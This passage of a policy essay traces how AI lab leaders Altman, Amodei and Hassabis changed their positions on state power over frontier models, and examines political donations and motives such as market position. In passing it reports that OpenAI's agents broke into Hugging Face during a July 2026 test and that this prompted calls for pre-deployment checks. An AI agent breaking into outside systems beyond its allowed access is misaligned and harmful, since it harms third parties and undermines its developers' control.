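5. Regulators could block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't give the levels, and would leave them to a qualified agency.

The power over training and internal use is new and important because it could cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also gives officials much more influence over a company's daily work than anything Altman proposed in 2023. The proposal comes from a man whose company had a bitter dispute with the Pentagon earlier that year.

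The waiting period could be hard to enforce because it exempts safety work. Developers use many of the same methods to make a model more obedient and to make it more useful, so a company could label much of its capability research as safety work. But the rule would require a real sacrifice from Anthropic. Amodei says Anthropic is already using AI to build AI, and a company that does this well gives up more by waiting than one that does it badly.

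Amodei paired the proposals with voluntary steps. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and planned to move more than 100 others. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

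Mowshowitz supports most of the package but doubts that the tests and risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them. He also questions Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, since Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out. He is right to ask, because Amodei has a financial interest in concluding that AI can be built safely.

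### Hassabis

Hassabis's position has changed least, partly because he has asked less of individual governments than the other chiefs have. In October 2023 he suggested starting with an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and later perhaps building stronger institutions. Such bodies need agreement among many countries, so Google has never had to accept or reject a particular law to be consistent with his request.

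Google's conduct is a better guide to what oversight it will tolerate. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing a detailed safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. Hassabis leads the laboratory that built the model, but we don't know what he advised.

### Where the money went

The political spending of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has often worked against OpenAI's stated goals. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also gave heavily. Leading the Future opposes restrictive AI rules and wants a national law to override state AI laws.

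Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. That law requires large developers to report safety incidents, one of the requirements OpenAI asked Congress to impose ten months later. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI was praising state laws as a route to a national standard while a group funded by its president paid to override them.

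Brockman has defended his political giving as personal. He argues that supporting AI doesn't mean opposing regulation, and that good policy should reduce the risks while staying flexible as the technology changes. His view is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with funding a group that set out to defeat the author of a fairly light disclosure law.

The Brockmans have reportedly withdrawn a second pledge to the group. The incidents of 2026 may have changed Greg Brockman's mind, or the donations may have become embarrassing for a company asking Congress for rules. He also co-wrote the November essay about limiting superintelligence, and if he believes it, he should want more legislators like Bores.

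In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, which is on the opposing side, had raised about $125 million in 2025, roughly six times as much.

Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action is at least consistent with its calls for oversight, which counts in its favour. But the sum was small for a company that raised $30 billion in the same month. Public First Action also supports tighter controls on chip exports, which hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The donation shows that Anthropic wanted its preferred policies enough to pay for them, but a company acting strategically would do the same.

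### Which explanation fits?

The two men's answers to one question, whether the state should be able to stop a model, changed like this:

| | Altman and OpenAI | Amodei and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence | Yes, if it fails safety tests |
| 2024 | Not by SB 1047, which should give way to federal rules | Only in narrow cases before harm occurs |
| 2025 | No | Not yet: disclosure first |
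| June 2026 | No: testing without approval | Yes, for four listed risks |
| September 2026 | Perhaps: "gates", but who controls them is open | Yes, and progress should slow as well |
| 30 November 2026 | No specific role for the state in the new proposal | Yes, including training and internal use |

A desire to protect OpenAI's market position explains Altman's first reversal fairly well. In May 2023 OpenAI had the best model and would have been among the first to get a licence. By May 2025 several competitors had caught up, among them the Chinese company DeepSeek, and with any delay OpenAI could have lost its place. Its financial interest had also grown. Altman told the Senate in writing in 2023 that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of OpenAI's investors and employees. OpenAI removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025.

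The same motive could explain the September 2026 request, because OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models and didn't know whether its rivals had too. A rule for everyone would let it regain the competitive position it had lost. But as the two-company game shows, a sincere company in that situation would also want such a rule, so the request doesn't help us choose between the explanations.

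The market explanation fits Amodei less well. It accounts for his support for SB 53 and for making rivals accept embedded evaluators, which he had already promised to accept at his own company, but not for his defence of state laws and liability or his support for a waiting period that would heavily burden his company.

The Business Times reports that Anthropic went public in mid-November, in the largest initial offering in history, two weeks before Amodei published an essay asking for a power to halt development. In June he had called for a power to block releases, and in September for slower progress, so nobody who bought the shares could have been very surprised, though the timing might suggest that he waited until he had the investors' money. The shares rose more than 10% on the day the essay came out, but the price was recovering from a fall and there were rumours of other news, so the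 rise doesn't prove that investors thought the proposals harmless.

OpenAI was preparing its own offering when it asked for mandatory rules. National standards might have reassured investors worried about the next Hugging Face, and a bill that overrode state laws would have reassured them more. This is a plausible motive, though there's no direct evidence that it influenced the request.

Altman's record also fits the view that he follows whoever holds power. He proposed a licensing agency when Democrats held the White House and the Senate, and said that requiring government approval would be disastrous when Republicans held both. Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump.

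The autumn of 2026 fits less well, because Trump was still president and opposed binding rules when OpenAI asked for them in September. The company may have been looking ahead to the midterm elections. On 1 November, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* on OpenAI's plans for after the vote and predicted that AI companies would face "a harsher Washington".

Democrats then won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. After this result, Altman and Brockman proposed standards that laboratories would agree among themselves, although Altman should have asked for more government if he simply sided with whoever held power. The proposal would make strategic sense only as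 an attempt to prevent a stricter law.

The result also makes calling for tough rules less risky for a laboratory chief than it may seem, because the chief knows that Trump may well stop them. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a strong AI bill, it would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. This applies equally to Amodei's essay and Altman's. However, Congress could attach some provisions to a defence or spending bill that the president needs to sign.

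Amodei's conduct in 2025 is hard to explain as an attempt to win favour with those in power. He fought the moratorium while Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, and the president's adviser publicly attacked him for supporting state laws.

Both men say new evidence changed their minds, and that explanation fits the events of 2026 well. In June, Altman wanted testing but no approval requirement. In July, his company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September OpenAI asked for checks that models must pass before deployment. Amodei also named the July attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. People ought to change their minds after events like these, and it would be unfair to treat every such change as a trick. But the incidents also brought lawsuits, investigations and angry voters, which would have pushed a strategic company in the same direction at the same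 time.

New evidence doesn't easily explain why Altman turned against prior approval between 2023 and 2025. Models became much more capable in those two years, so someone who had wanted licences for powerful models should have wanted them more. He could argue for a higher threshold because GPT-4 had turned out to be less harmful than people feared and China was closer than they thought, but neither point is a reason to call the whole idea disastrous.

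The most charitable account is that Altman has always wanted strict rules for the most capable systems and light ones for everything else. It explains his lobbying in Europe, his 2023 post about superintelligence, and the rules OpenAI requested in September for frontier systems only. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe share this view.

Altman's threshold for regulation gave very little protection, even if he sincerely believed in it, because it kept moving ahead of OpenAI's products. SB 1047 covered only very expensive models, and OpenAI still opposed it. In 2025 Altman rejected prior approval without asking for an exception for more dangerous systems. Until September 2026, whenever someone proposed a binding rule that would have covered OpenAI's current or next model, the company judged that model to be below the threshold.

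Amodei has been more consistent about which systems need strict rules than about when the rules should start. He asked for mandatory tests in 2023, preferred to wait in 2024 and 2025, and returned to mandatory tests in 2026. His stated reason for waiting, that nobody yet knew what to test for, is better than any Altman has given for his first reversal. Waiting also suited Amodei's young company, which was growing very fast, and it used up two years in which Congress could have built the agency he now wants.
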